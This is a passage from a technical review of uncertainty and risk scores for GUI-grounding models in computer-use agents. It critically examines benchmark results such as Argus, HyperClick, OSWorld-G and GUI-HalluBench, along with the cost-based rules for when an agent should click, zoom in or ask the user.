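On ScreenSpot-Pro, every sampling score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is at or near chance, and the highest is 0.505. CoCoA and the share near the main click are also near chance, at 0.509 and 0.508. On the other three datasets, the model's best sampling score ranges from 0.733 to 0.776.

The immediate cause is almost certainly that the five samples nearly always agreed, whether the click was right or wrong. CoCoA-1MCA and perplexity both score 0.741 and have a PRR of 0.502, as expected if $A$ is 1 for almost every item, since $1 - C \cdot A$ then ranks clicks by their probability alone.

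It is less clear why they agreed, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain it. They attribute the average drop of 0.277 across the sampling scores, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to this one, to scale. But that drop is specific to ScreenSpot-Pro. On the other datasets, self-consistency changes by +0.045, +0.018 and −0.011 between the two models.

A fault in this one run, such as a sampling temperature left near 0, seems more likely. The model's samples vary enough to be useful on ScreenSpot-v2, where it is right 92.7% of the time, and they should vary more on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it is right only 44.7% of the time. Its clicks also moved in informative ways when the input changed (HEDGE 0.711, IMGHEDGE 0.735). Counting identical samples in the benchmark's per-item records would settle the question. Until then, this result shows how sampling scores fail when the samples don't vary,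 but it is poor evidence that larger models repeat their mistakes more often.

### The cost of extra calls

The table counts the model calls behind each click, including the click that the agent executes.

| Signal | Calls per click |
| --- | --- |
| Token probability, hidden states, attention | 1 |
| HEDGE or IMGHEDGE | 4 |
| Self-consistency, semantic entropy, CoCoA, share near the main click | 6 |
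| SafeGround | 10 |

Drawing ten samples per click raises a 30-click task from 30 model calls to 300. The delay can grow by much less than a factor of ten, because the samples don't depend on each other and can run in parallel. With an open-weight model, the software can also process the screenshot once and reuse the result for every sample. This avoids most of the computation, since the coordinates are only a few tokens long. IMGHEDGE can't reuse the result because each altered screenshot is a new image.

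With an API-only model, the operator may have to pay for the screenshot again on each call. Kumar and colleagues spent $85.75 on GPT-5.4 calls and $54.79 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 calls to compute all eight signals on ScreenSpot-Pro.

For an open-weight model, a token score or a hidden-state probe is a better first choice than resampling because it takes less compute and ranks errors better on average. Resampling is more useful when internal signals are unavailable, but even then the same calls could be used to improve accuracy instead. Three rounds of cropping the screenshot and clicking again take four calls, compared with six for self-consistency, and zooming in can correct an error that repeated clicks on the full screenshot would at best detect.

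## Confidence the model states in words

The software can also ask the model how sure it is. This usually takes at most one extra call and needs only a text reply, so it works with most models available only through an API.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose the model responds to "click Copy Path" with (1302, 667), three pixels below the right row. Argus includes three ways of getting a confidence score for that click:

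- In the one-turn form, the prompt asks for the click and a number together. If the model writes 0.9, the risk score is 0.1.
- In the two-turn form, the model clicks first, and a follow-up message asks for the number.
- For P(True), the software shows the model its own click, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability that the model gives to the word "True". This requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work for the API-only models.

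Other researchers vary the wording. Li, Wu and Meng, for example, include one baseline in which the model gives a rating from 1 to 10 and another in which it criticises its answer before giving its confidence.

All three forms probably have a weakness when the click is just a pair of coordinates. To detect that (1302, 667) is wrong, the model has to work out which menu row is 667 pixels down, which is very similar to the task it just failed. Its confidence may therefore reflect how hard the request looks more than whether this click hit the target.

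### Results in Argus

Kumar and colleagues report that the one-turn form has a mean AUROC of 0.539 for the two specialist grounding models, 0.597 for the two general open-weight models and 0.684 for the three API-only models. They suggest that instruction training may explain why the general open-weight models score higher than the specialist models, and that the API-only models' further lead is a sign of greater capability or self-knowledge.

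Averages for individual models, calculated from the same results across the four datasets, don't fit that explanation well.

| Model | One turn | Two turns | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.69 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | – |
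| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.84 | – |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a specialist, but its one-turn average matches that of the general models. The low specialist average comes entirely from POINTS-GUI-G-8B, whose stated confidence is no better than chance. The high API-only average depends just as heavily on Gemini. The other two API-only models average 0.61, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

For open-weight models, stated confidence is the weakest of the seven families of signals. Even when the best of its three forms is chosen for each cell, its AUROC averages only 0.630, compared with 0.678 for perturbation scores and 0.830 for hidden-state scores. P(True) works moderately well for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its AUROC falls to 0.384 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model tends to give "True" a higher probability when its click is wrong. An operator would need labelled clicks to detect this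 reversal.

*SafeGround* argues that self-assessment relies on strong instruction-following and often fails when models don't reason explicitly about confidence. The results for POINTS-GUI-G-8B are consistent with that but don't show the cause.

Stated confidence does better among the API-only models, where it is the best of the eight available signals in 6 of 12 cells. Three of those cells are for Gemini. One is for Claude on ScreenSpot-v2, where the AUROC is only 0.648 and the other signals are mostly near chance. The remaining two are for GPT-5.4. On UI-Vision, stated confidence leads by only 0.723 to 0.715, but on OSWorld-G its two-turn form reaches 0.770, compared with 0.674 for the best signal from another family. These results are decent evidence that stated confidence is worth testing on an API-only model, but only weakly suggest that it will be the best choice.

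### Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-v2

The highest AUROC for any API-only model is 0.966, from Gemini's one-turn confidence on ScreenSpot-v2. On the same dataset, one-turn confidence scores 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude. Gemini's two-turn confidence scores 0.959, so its high score doesn't depend on the one-turn form.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the result was an artefact by looking at the scores of individual items. They had scores for 273 items from a fixed subset of 300, which fell into two groups:

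| Group | Items | Average risk score | Clicks that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 125 | 0.059 | 95.2% |
| High risk | 148 | 1.000 | 2.0% |

They conclude that Gemini's confidence is informative here, because the clicks in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong. They leave open whether it would still be informative if the model could use tools.

The groups separate right from wrong clicks extremely well. But an average risk of 1.000 means that Gemini's recorded confidence was essentially zero for all 148 items in the second group. It would be strange for a strong model to click on 148 ordinary screens while reporting no confidence in any of those clicks.

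Gemini's accuracy is also strange. The percentages in the table imply about 122 correct clicks out of 273, or 44.7%, the same accuracy the benchmark lists for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2, so that figure probably comes from these 273 items rather than the full 1,272. But in the low-risk group, Gemini is right 95.2% of the time, about as often as the best open-weight model on this dataset. Gemini seems to handle nearly half the items very well and fail on the rest for some other reason.

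Formatting failures are one possible reason. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes mixed coordinate conventions and omitted the one-turn confidence on about half of its calls. They recorded the omitted confidences as missing values, which AUROC can't use, so the analysis must either drop those items or fill in a number. If half the confidences were missing on ScreenSpot-v2, dropping those items would leave about 150 of the 300, but 273 have scores. The high-risk group makes up 54% of those 273, close to the share of calls with no stated confidence.

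Some step in the analysis may have given a risk of 1 to items with no stated confidence. If the same responses also lacked a usable click, they would count as wrong, and the score would predict errors almost perfectly. A yes-or-no flag for whether an item is in the high-risk group would have an AUROC of about 0.968, so the finer differences between Gemini's confidence scores contribute essentially nothing to the AUROC of 0.966.

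The pattern across datasets is suggestive too. Gemini's stated confidence performs best where its accuracy falls furthest behind GPT-5.4's.

| Dataset | Gemini's accuracy minus GPT-5.4's (points) | AUROC of Gemini's one-turn confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | −42.3 | 0.966 |
| OSWorld-G | −35.6 | 0.880 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | −5.4 | 0.817 |
| UI-Vision | −4.1 | 0.636 |

Still, this explanation has problems. The rate of missing confidences is a rough figure for Gemini's calls in general, and it may have been much lower on ScreenSpot-v2. Kumar and colleagues also report missing confidences only for the one-turn form, yet the two-turn form does almost as well. A failure that left no readable click to ask about could affect both forms, but the paper does not show that this happened. Gemini may also have actually written 0 on those items, for example because it received a faulty image.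 The confidence would then be genuine, but it would detect a fault in the test set-up rather than ordinary grounding errors.

Kumar and colleagues list the raw API responses among their released records, so someone could settle the question by counting how many of the 148 responses contain both a stated confidence of 0 and a readable click, then recomputing AUROC using only responses that contain both a click and a number. Until then, the AUROC of 0.966 is a poor guide to what an operator should expect. If the score mostly detects malformed responses, it adds nothing, because the code that reads the coordinates can already detect those.

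### HyperClick's training target

Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. HyperClick, which had the lower calibration error in the ScreenSpot-Pro comparison at the start, outputs a point followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained it with separate rewards for hitting the target and for stating the right confidence.

They define the right confidence using the position of the click in the target box. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$ with its centre at $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$, the training target is

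$$
T(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \begin{cases} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\dfrac{\hat{x}-\mu_x}{\alpha w}\right)^2 + \left(\dfrac{\hat{y}-\mu_y}{\alpha h}\right)^2\right]\right) & \text{inside the box} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{outside.} \end{cases}
$$

This is a truncated Gaussian, a bell-shaped surface that is 1 at the centre of the box and drops to 0 outside it. The scale factor $\alpha$ sets how quickly the target falls towards the edges. The confidence reward is one minus the squared error, as in the Brier score:

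$$
R_{\text{confidence}} = 1 - (\hat{c} - T)^2 ,
$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the confidence that the model wrote. The total reward adds 1 for a click inside the box and a further reward for using the right output format.

The target is not the probability that the click is correct. Every click inside the box is correct, but the target depends heavily on where in the box it lands:

| Position of a correct click | Target with $\alpha = 1/2$ | Target with $\alpha = 1/4$ |
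| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just inside the middle of an edge | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Just inside a corner | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Average, if clicks spread evenly over the box | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha = 1/4$. In the menu example, a click 110 pixels right of the centre of the "Copy Path" row copies the path just as well as a click at the centre, but the off-centre click has a target of 0.19.

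A squared-error reward is highest, on average, when the model states the expected value of the target:

$$
\hat{c}^{\,*} = P(\text{correct}) \times \mathbb{E}[\,T \mid \text{correct}\,] .
$$

If a model has an 80% chance of hitting the box and its correct clicks have an average confidence target of 0.6, the best confidence to state is 0.48. A perfectly trained HyperClick would therefore be underconfident about whether its clicks are correct. This might not much affect how well its confidence ranks clicks, since clicks near an edge are probably riskier than clicks at the centre. But users would need to map its confidence to observed error rates before reading it as a probability.

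Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives a simpler target of 1 for every correct click and 0 for every wrong one, which would reward the model for stating its true probability of being correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this and got 47.7% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 48.2% for $\alpha = 1/4$. The difference is about eight items out of 1,581, well within sampling error. They didn't report calibration for each scale factor, so their results give little reason to prefer the Gaussian target.

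### Training and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. To build the training set, they ran the larger model on public GUI datasets, found the items it got wrong, sampled eight more answers for each and kept the correct ones. They added an equal number of items it had got right the first time, to stabilise training and teach the output format. They report about 30,000 samples, although the sources they list add up to about 51,000.

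They then trained the model for one epoch with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each instruction, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Accuracy rose a lot. HyperClick-7B gained about 21 points over the original model's published score on ScreenSpot-Pro and about 5 on ScreenSpot-v2, where it reached 93.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to confidence training, but their own comparison of rewards on ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't support this:

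| Rewards besides format | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47.5 |
| Correct click | 47.7 |
| Confidence | 48.0 |
| Both | 48.2 |

The whole range is 0.7 points, or about 11 items. Rewarding only the format produces nearly all of the gain, so the improvement presumably comes from the training examples or another part of the set-up.

### How reliable HyperClick's confidence is

The evidence on confidence itself is stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro for clicks with stated confidence at or above various thresholds. The figures are percentages of correct clicks, and the "all clicks" row comes from their own runs.

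| Stated confidence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiMo-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | HyperClick-3B | HyperClick-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All clicks | 22.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| At least 0.5 | 24.9 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| At least 0.75 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 37.5 | 76.0 | 64.6 |
| At least 0.9 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| At least 0.95 | 24.7 | 30.0 | 40.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

For the untrained models, raising the confidence threshold barely improves accuracy. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is right about 37% of the time whether one accepts every click or only those with a confidence of at least 0.9. The same threshold raises HyperClick-7B's accuracy from 48.2% to 71.2%, so its confidence is a better guide to which clicks are correct than that of the untrained models.

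Zhang and colleagues don't report how many clicks pass each threshold. The clicks that pass can't include more correct ones than the model made in total, so at most 61% of HyperClick-7B's clicks can have a confidence of 0.95 or more. The actual share could be far smaller. Without that share or an AUROC, we can't tell whether HyperClick's confidence is better than a hidden-state probe on the original model, which needs no retraining.

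HyperClick-7B is also still overconfident. More than a fifth of its clicks with a stated confidence of at least 0.95 are wrong. This is more surprising given the training target, which with $\alpha = 1/4$ exceeds 0.95 only when the click is within about 8% of the box's width or height from the centre. A model that had fully learned the target would state such high confidence only for clicks that were almost certain to land that close to the centre.

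The model's stated confidence also varies somewhat when sampled. Zhang and colleagues fixed each click, sampled the confidence eight times at temperature 1, and found an average variance of about 0.02. This corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.14, enough to move a click's confidence from 0.95 to 0.81, though they call the variance very low. The variation should disappear at temperature 0, which they use for normal operation.

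### Whether HyperClick needs the target box

HyperClick uses the annotated target region only to compute rewards during training. At inference time, it takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs a click and a confidence. *SafeGround* misreads this when it objects that methods like HyperClick estimate uncertainty from the annotated region and so can't work at inference time, when there is no annotation.

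HyperClick needs thousands of annotated boxes for training and access to the model's weights, so an operator can't apply it to an API-only model. SafeGround doesn't need the weights, but it also needs annotated boxes because it sets its threshold on a held-out labelled set.

### Other rewards, and the effect of tools

Another possible flaw in HyperClick's reward is that a correct click and a wrong click can earn the same total. If the stated confidence is 0, a correct click at the centre of the box earns 1 for the click and 0 for the confidence, while a wrong click earns 0 for the click and 1 for the confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out this overlap in a similar reward for language models and warn that it may make training unstable.

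Their alternative separates the two cases. With $q$ as the stated confidence and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ as positive constants, the reward is

$$
R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}
$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. In agents that answer questions by searching a text collection, Xuan and colleagues found that training with calibration rewards cut expected calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, both in relative terms. The AUROC gain matters more here because it means the training did more than scale down every confidence. These agents don't click on anything, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would carry over to GUI grounding.

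Xuan and colleagues also found that tools can raise or lower stated confidence. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with tools it had only been prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning with the tools. They compared average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it rose from 0.859 without tools to 0.967 after reinforcement learning with web search. On the maths problems in MATH-500, it fell from 0.971 without tools to 0.890 after reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. They argue that search results are noisy and encourage false certainty, while running code gives the model definite feedback.

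That explanation is plausible, but the two tools were tested on different kinds of questions, with one small model. The comparison also covers only wrong answers. Code may have lowered confidence on correct answers by just as much, in which case confidence would be no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

For a computer-use agent, zooming in on a screenshot is probably more like search than like running code, because it gives the model more to look at but no feedback on whether a click would be right. If so, zooming could make an agent more accurate but also more confident in the clicks it still gets wrong. Argus can't test this, because its API-only models had no tools.

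## Ambiguous instructions, missing targets and altered screens

A risk score can be high because the model doesn't recognise the right element or because the instruction doesn't determine which element is right. An agent should respond differently in these two cases, but most scores don't distinguish them.

### Uncertainty in the request and in the model

Suppose a window has two identical "Delete" buttons, each for a different file, and the instruction is "click Delete". If the user is equally likely to mean either file, even a perfect model will be wrong half the time. Now suppose the instruction has one correct target, an unlabelled icon, but the model doesn't know what the icon means.

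If the screen has two delete buttons and the request doesn't specify a file, the agent should ask the user which file to delete, because a closer look or a stronger model can't show which one the user meant. When the request is clear but the agent doesn't recognize an icon, it may be able to identify the icon by looking more closely or using a stronger model, without interrupting the user.

Lin and colleagues give the standard terms for this distinction: epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more training data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which generally doesn't. The uncertainty about "click Delete" is aleatoric in this sense, even though one more sentence from the user would remove it.

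Repeated clicks from a single model can't separate the two cases. If half of them land on each of two elements, the request may be ambiguous or the model may be guessing, and *SafeGround*'s ambiguity score would be high either way. Comparing different models is more informative. Let $q_m$ be the distribution of model $m$'s clicks over the elements on the screen, $\bar q$ the average of these distributions over $M$ models, and $H$ the entropy. Then

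$$
\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{doubt within each model}} + \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{disagreement between models}} .
$$

With two models, the clearest cases are:

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Doubt within models | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical buttons | Half its clicks on each | Half its clicks on each | 0.69 | 0 |
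| Unknown icon | All clicks on one icon | All clicks on another | 0 | 0.69 |

Real models may not follow this pattern. If the two models always click the upper of two identical buttons, both terms are 0 even though the request is ambiguous. If neither model can identify an icon, both may split their clicks between the same two candidates, so the request would appear ambiguous.

A more direct test is to ask a VLM how many elements on the screen fit the instruction. Jandial and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous instructions from a dataset. The check missed some, mostly instructions that identified an element only by its neighbours, such as an icon between a list and a sidebar. They had to recheck those on a crop around the target, add visual details to the ones that failed, and review the results by hand. Because they used the check to clean data, their work doesn't show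 how well it would help an agent decide when to ask for clarification.

Argus doesn't separate uncertainty in the request from uncertainty in the model. People who build grounding datasets also try to write instructions with one right answer, so the AUROCs in Argus probably almost entirely reflect uncertainty in the model. They are little evidence that any of the 27 signals would detect the problem with the two "Delete" buttons.

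### Instructions for elements that aren't on the screen

Sometimes no element on the screen matches the instruction. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, which introduced OSWorld-G, gives the example of an instruction to open Firefox when the screen shows no Firefox icon. A planning model can issue such an instruction by mistake. The grounding model should then report that the target is missing, so that the agent can scroll, open another window or ask the user. Of OSWorld-G's 564 items, 54 have instructions with no matching element.

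*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes subtler mismatches between instruction and screen, in which the instruction gets an attribute wrong ("click the blue button" when the button is red), assumes a different state (adding the second product to the cart when there is only one) or contradicts the content (selecting an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03).

The point-in-box rule can't grade items whose target is missing, because they have no box. An evaluator needs a separate rule that counts a refusal as correct and any click as wrong. An empty box doesn't work, because a refusal has no coordinates and would count as wrong along with every click. The normalised miss distance is also undefined, since there is no target centre to measure from and no box size to divide by.

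Kumar and colleagues report point-in-box accuracy for all four datasets but don't explain how Argus handled the 54 items, and readers can't tell from the published accuracies whether they were dropped. With all 564 items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 34.1% is impossible, because 192 correct clicks round to 34.0% and 193 to 34.2%. With only the 510 feasible items, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 51.3% is impossible, because 261 correct clicks round to 51.2% and 262 to 51.4%. Assuming normal rounding, at least one model's accuracy must therefore come from a different number of items.

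How Argus treated these items could affect its results considerably. If Argus counted all 54 as errors, they would make up about 28% of POINTS-GUI-G-8B's errors on the full set, and a signal that detected missing targets would get a higher AUROC. If Argus dropped them, its OSWorld-G results don't cover missing targets.

### How often models refuse

The best score on OSWorld-G's 54 refusal items was 38.9%, or 21 correct. With so few items, sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way. JEDI, the OSWorld-G team's own model, rarely refused, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model tested that refused at all.

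JEDI's result is surprising because its training data included over 2.6 million refusal examples. These examples paired instructions with unrelated screenshots, and the mismatches were probably too easy to spot. An instruction for a photo editor plainly doesn't fit a spreadsheet, but a real screen may show the Thunderbird icon when the instruction asks for Firefox.

A model that refused every instruction would score 100% on the 54 infeasible items in OSWorld-G, so *MEGA-GUI* (2025) also measures how often a system wrongly refuses the 510 feasible ones. A checker that refused 80% of infeasible instructions and 10% of feasible ones would make 43 correct refusals and 51 wrong ones on this benchmark. If only one instruction in a hundred named a missing element, the same checker would make about 12 wrong refusals for each correct one.

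### GUI-HalluBench

Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, introduced a much larger test of missing targets, GUI-HalluBench. They collected about 5,000 English and Chinese screens from phones, websites and desktop programs. A model suggested misleading instructions for suitable screens, and at least three people reviewed each one. The final set has 1,000 items in each language and tests two kinds of error:

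- In a "confusion hallucination", the target is on the screen but the model picks something similar, such as "Table Tennis" instead of "Tennis". About 40% of the items test this, and the score is the share of targets that the model locates correctly. (Tao and colleagues use the same term for clicks that land near no icon.)
- In a "fabricated hallucination", the target is missing but the model returns coordinates anyway. One item asks for a "Bus Ticket" icon on a screen that has none. About 60% of the items test this, and the score is the share that the model rejects.

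All figures in the table are percentages. The last row is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers trained to avoid both errors.

| Model | Located, English | Rejected, English | Located, Chinese | Rejected, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7 | 71.6 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 67.8 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8 | 41.1 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
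| JEDI-7B | 63.3 | 43.5 | 61.3 | 39.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0 | 62.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 69.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 76.9 |

JEDI-7B locates English targets about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, but it returns coordinates for 56.5% of missing targets, compared with 32.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training for grounding may lead a model to return a location for every instruction. GUI-Owl-7B, also a GUI model, rejects far more missing targets than JEDI-7B, so the problem isn't inevitable in GUI models.

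Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that open-source models beat closed-source ones depends on averaging the two scores. For missing targets alone, Gemini 2.0 has the highest rejection rate of any model without the special training, narrowly ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B.

The rejection rates are also hard to interpret because the main prompt tells the model to output only four coordinates. A model that followed this exactly could never reject anything, so the score partly measures how readily a model breaks the required format. JEDI rejects around 40% of missing targets here but rarely refuses on OSWorld-G, which suggests that the set-up matters a lot. The benchmark doesn't report false refusals separately, so GPT-4o's low location scores could come from inaccurate coordinates or from refusing when the target was there.

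Zhang and colleagues argue that both kinds of error come from failing to read the screen properly, because models that list its elements more accurately tend to do better. This pattern has large exceptions. When listing the elements on English screens, GPT-4o finds only 10.2% of them and CogAgent-9B finds 19.4%, yet GPT-4o rejects 69.4% of missing targets and CogAgent-9B rejects 33.6%.

Asking the model to list the elements before giving coordinates helped only slightly, raising GPT-4o's rejection rate on English screens from 69.4% to 70.2%. Training helped more, with Qwen3-VL-8B gaining 6.5 points in English and 7.3 in Chinese. Its training data included 10,000 screens with misleading instructions written for each one, which are probably more useful than JEDI's random pairs. But the data also included about 1.2 million examples from public datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the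 cause. The trained model still returns coordinates for about a quarter of missing targets.

An agent needs an explicit way to refuse. *LookAgain* (2026) gives its grounding agent one tool for locating an element and another for either confirming the location or reporting that the instruction doesn't apply. *HalluClear* (2026) uses a judge model to check whether each element in the agent's reasoning is on the screen. If every sampled click lands on the same lookalike, either check could catch the error, while measuring the scatter of the clicks would probably miss it.

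### Different descriptions of the same element

Jandial and colleagues tested whether 12 models would click the same element when instructions described it by its appearance, its position or its neighbours. Their automatic pipeline worked as follows:

1. They started with 173 desktop screenshots, mostly from Windows, and removed those with too few elements.
2. A tool called OmniParser found the elements, and GPT-4.1 rated how easily each could be confused with others.
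3. From the most confusable elements, the pipeline chose one large, clearly visible target per screenshot. After further filtering, 100 screenshots remained.
4. GPT-4.1 wrote varied descriptions of each target, then checked that they were accurate, used spatial words correctly and fitted only one element.
5. The researchers reviewed the results by hand, leaving 1,712 instructions, or about 17 per target.

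They also made small changes to the wording, such as spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of clicks outside the target box in both tests, along with the ScreenSpot-Pro accuracies that Jandial and colleagues took from other papers.

| Model | Misses, varied descriptions | Misses, small wording changes | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5 | 3.0 | 36.6 |
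| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6 | 2.5 | 61.6 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6 | 1.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4 | 2.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2 | 4.8 | 27.6 |
| JEDI-7B | 77.4 | 7.6 | 39.5 |

A good ScreenSpot-Pro score doesn't guarantee that a model can handle varied descriptions. JEDI-7B beats UGround-V1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro by 8.4 points but misses more than three times as often when descriptions vary. The 61.6% score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B looks wrong, since Kumar and colleagues measured 40.7%, and it may belong to a larger version of the model.

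Small wording changes seem to cause few misses, but the miss rates are low partly because Jandial and colleagues reworded only the clearest instructions. The low rates may still help explain why HEDGE, which rewords the instruction, is a fairly weak risk score. Describing the element completely differently would be a harder test, but software would first have to identify which element the user meant.

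Jandial and colleagues also built a "diagnosis agent" that searches for instructions a given model can't follow. GPT-4.1 suggests why the instructions the model followed correctly were easy, then writes harder ones, for up to ten rounds. A final step picks the instruction that seems most accurate and least likely to fit another element.

The reported success rate of up to 84% is the share of failure-causing instructions that human reviewers judged to be correct descriptions of the target. It is not the share of all instructions on which models failed, or the share of screens on which the agent found a failure. The researchers tested the agent on only 50 screenshots and two models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B.

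They then gave other models the valid instructions that UGround-V1-7B had failed on. The percentages imply about 32 instructions, of which Operator failed on 4 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 11. These instructions had a right answer, so the uncertainty was in the model, and a stronger model usually resolved it. However, JEDI-7B failed on 24, so the choice of second model matters.

### Do risk scores rise on altered screens?

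A score that works on familiar screens is useful on altered ones only if it rises when the model makes more mistakes. Jandial and colleagues altered their screenshots by cropping the area around the target or by shrinking the whole screenshot into a window on a desktop background. They also measured how widely a model's clicks scattered when the same target was described in different ways, using the clicks' distance from their average position divided by the diagonal of the target box. A perturbation score measures something similar.

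| Model | Misses (%): original, crop, window | Scatter: original, crop, window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5, 14.0, 33.1 | 0.32, 0.24, 1.02 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6, 33.2, 38.9 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.91 |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 26.5, 41.5, 44.0 | 0.39, 0.25, 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2, 46.8, 73.1 | 0.45, 0.36, 1.74 |

In the window test, the average miss rate rose from 37.5% to 56.6%. Misses rose for all 12 models, and scatter rose with them, as a useful risk score should. In the crop test, scatter fell for all 12 models, but misses rose for eight of them. A cut-off based on scatter would have let through more clicks from those eight models even though they had become less accurate.

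Geometry probably explains some of this. Clicks can't land as far apart in a crop, and a smaller target box makes the same distance count for more in the window test. But an operator who uses a fixed cut-off on scatter would face the same effects. The scatter figures are also averages over all targets, so they don't show whether the misses had the highest scores.

The window test changes the target's size, position and surroundings together, so it can't show the separate effect of a new theme, resolution, layout or pop-up. Argus doesn't isolate these effects either. IMGHEDGE alters screenshots to compute a risk score for a click on the original, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the other scores rise on altered screens. If someone designs a screen to mislead the agent, the model can be confidently wrong.

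Some scores might barely rise. MAI-UI-8B's average token probability hardly changed between the two ScreenSpot sets, so a cut-off chosen on the easier set would probably let through many of the extra errors on the harder one.

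## Deciding when to click: thresholds, deferral and screen regions with error guarantees

To turn a risk score into a decision, the software needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what a mistake would cost.

### Weighing a wrong click against a question

Let $p$ be the probability that a click is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong click and $A$ the cost of interrupting the user, in the same units. Clicking costs $pC$ on average and asking costs $A$, so the agent should ask when

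$$
p > \frac{A}{C} .
$$

If asking the user has a loss of 1, the agent should ask when its probability of error exceeds 50% for a harmless click, such as switching tabs, where an error has a loss of 2. This threshold falls to 5% for a click where an error has a loss of 20, and to 0.5% for a payment where the loss is 200. An agent that uses one threshold for every click will therefore ask too often about tabs and too rarely about payments.

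The loss from a miss also depends on where the click might land. Suppose a miss near "Copy Path" usually has a loss of 2, but one miss in ten hits "Delete" and has a loss of 200. The average loss is then 21.8, and the limit on the probability of a miss drops from 50% to 4.6%, even though the user asked for a harmless action.

The rule assumes that the agent will click correctly once the user answers. If it would still miss with probability $q$, the limit rises to $q + A/C$. Asking which file to delete leaves $q$ near 0, but an answer does little to help a model that can't find the button.

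The same comparison works for other responses, such as zooming in. Suppose a click has a 40% chance of being wrong, and zooming in halves that chance but adds a loss of 0.1. If a wrong click has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.8 for clicking, 0.5 for zooming and then clicking, and 1 for asking, so the agent should zoom. For the payment, the three expected losses are 80, 40.1 and 1, so it should ask.

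All of this requires a reliable estimate of $p$, and very small values are hard to estimate accurately. With 300 labelled clicks, an operator can tell a 10% error rate from a 40% one, but not 0.5% from 1%.

### How SafeGround sets its threshold

*SafeGround* avoids estimating a probability for each click. The operator instead chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ for the clicks that the agent executes, and the method looks for a cut-off on its dispersion score that keeps the error rate below $\alpha$. It works as follows:

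1. For each of $N$ labelled calibration items, code computes the dispersion score $u_i$ and records whether the click was wrong ($y_i = 1$) or right ($y_i = 0$).
2. For a candidate cut-off $\tau$, it counts the accepted clicks and the errors among them:

$$
n(\tau) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}(u_i \le \tau), \qquad X(\tau) = \sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{1}(u_i \le \tau).
$$

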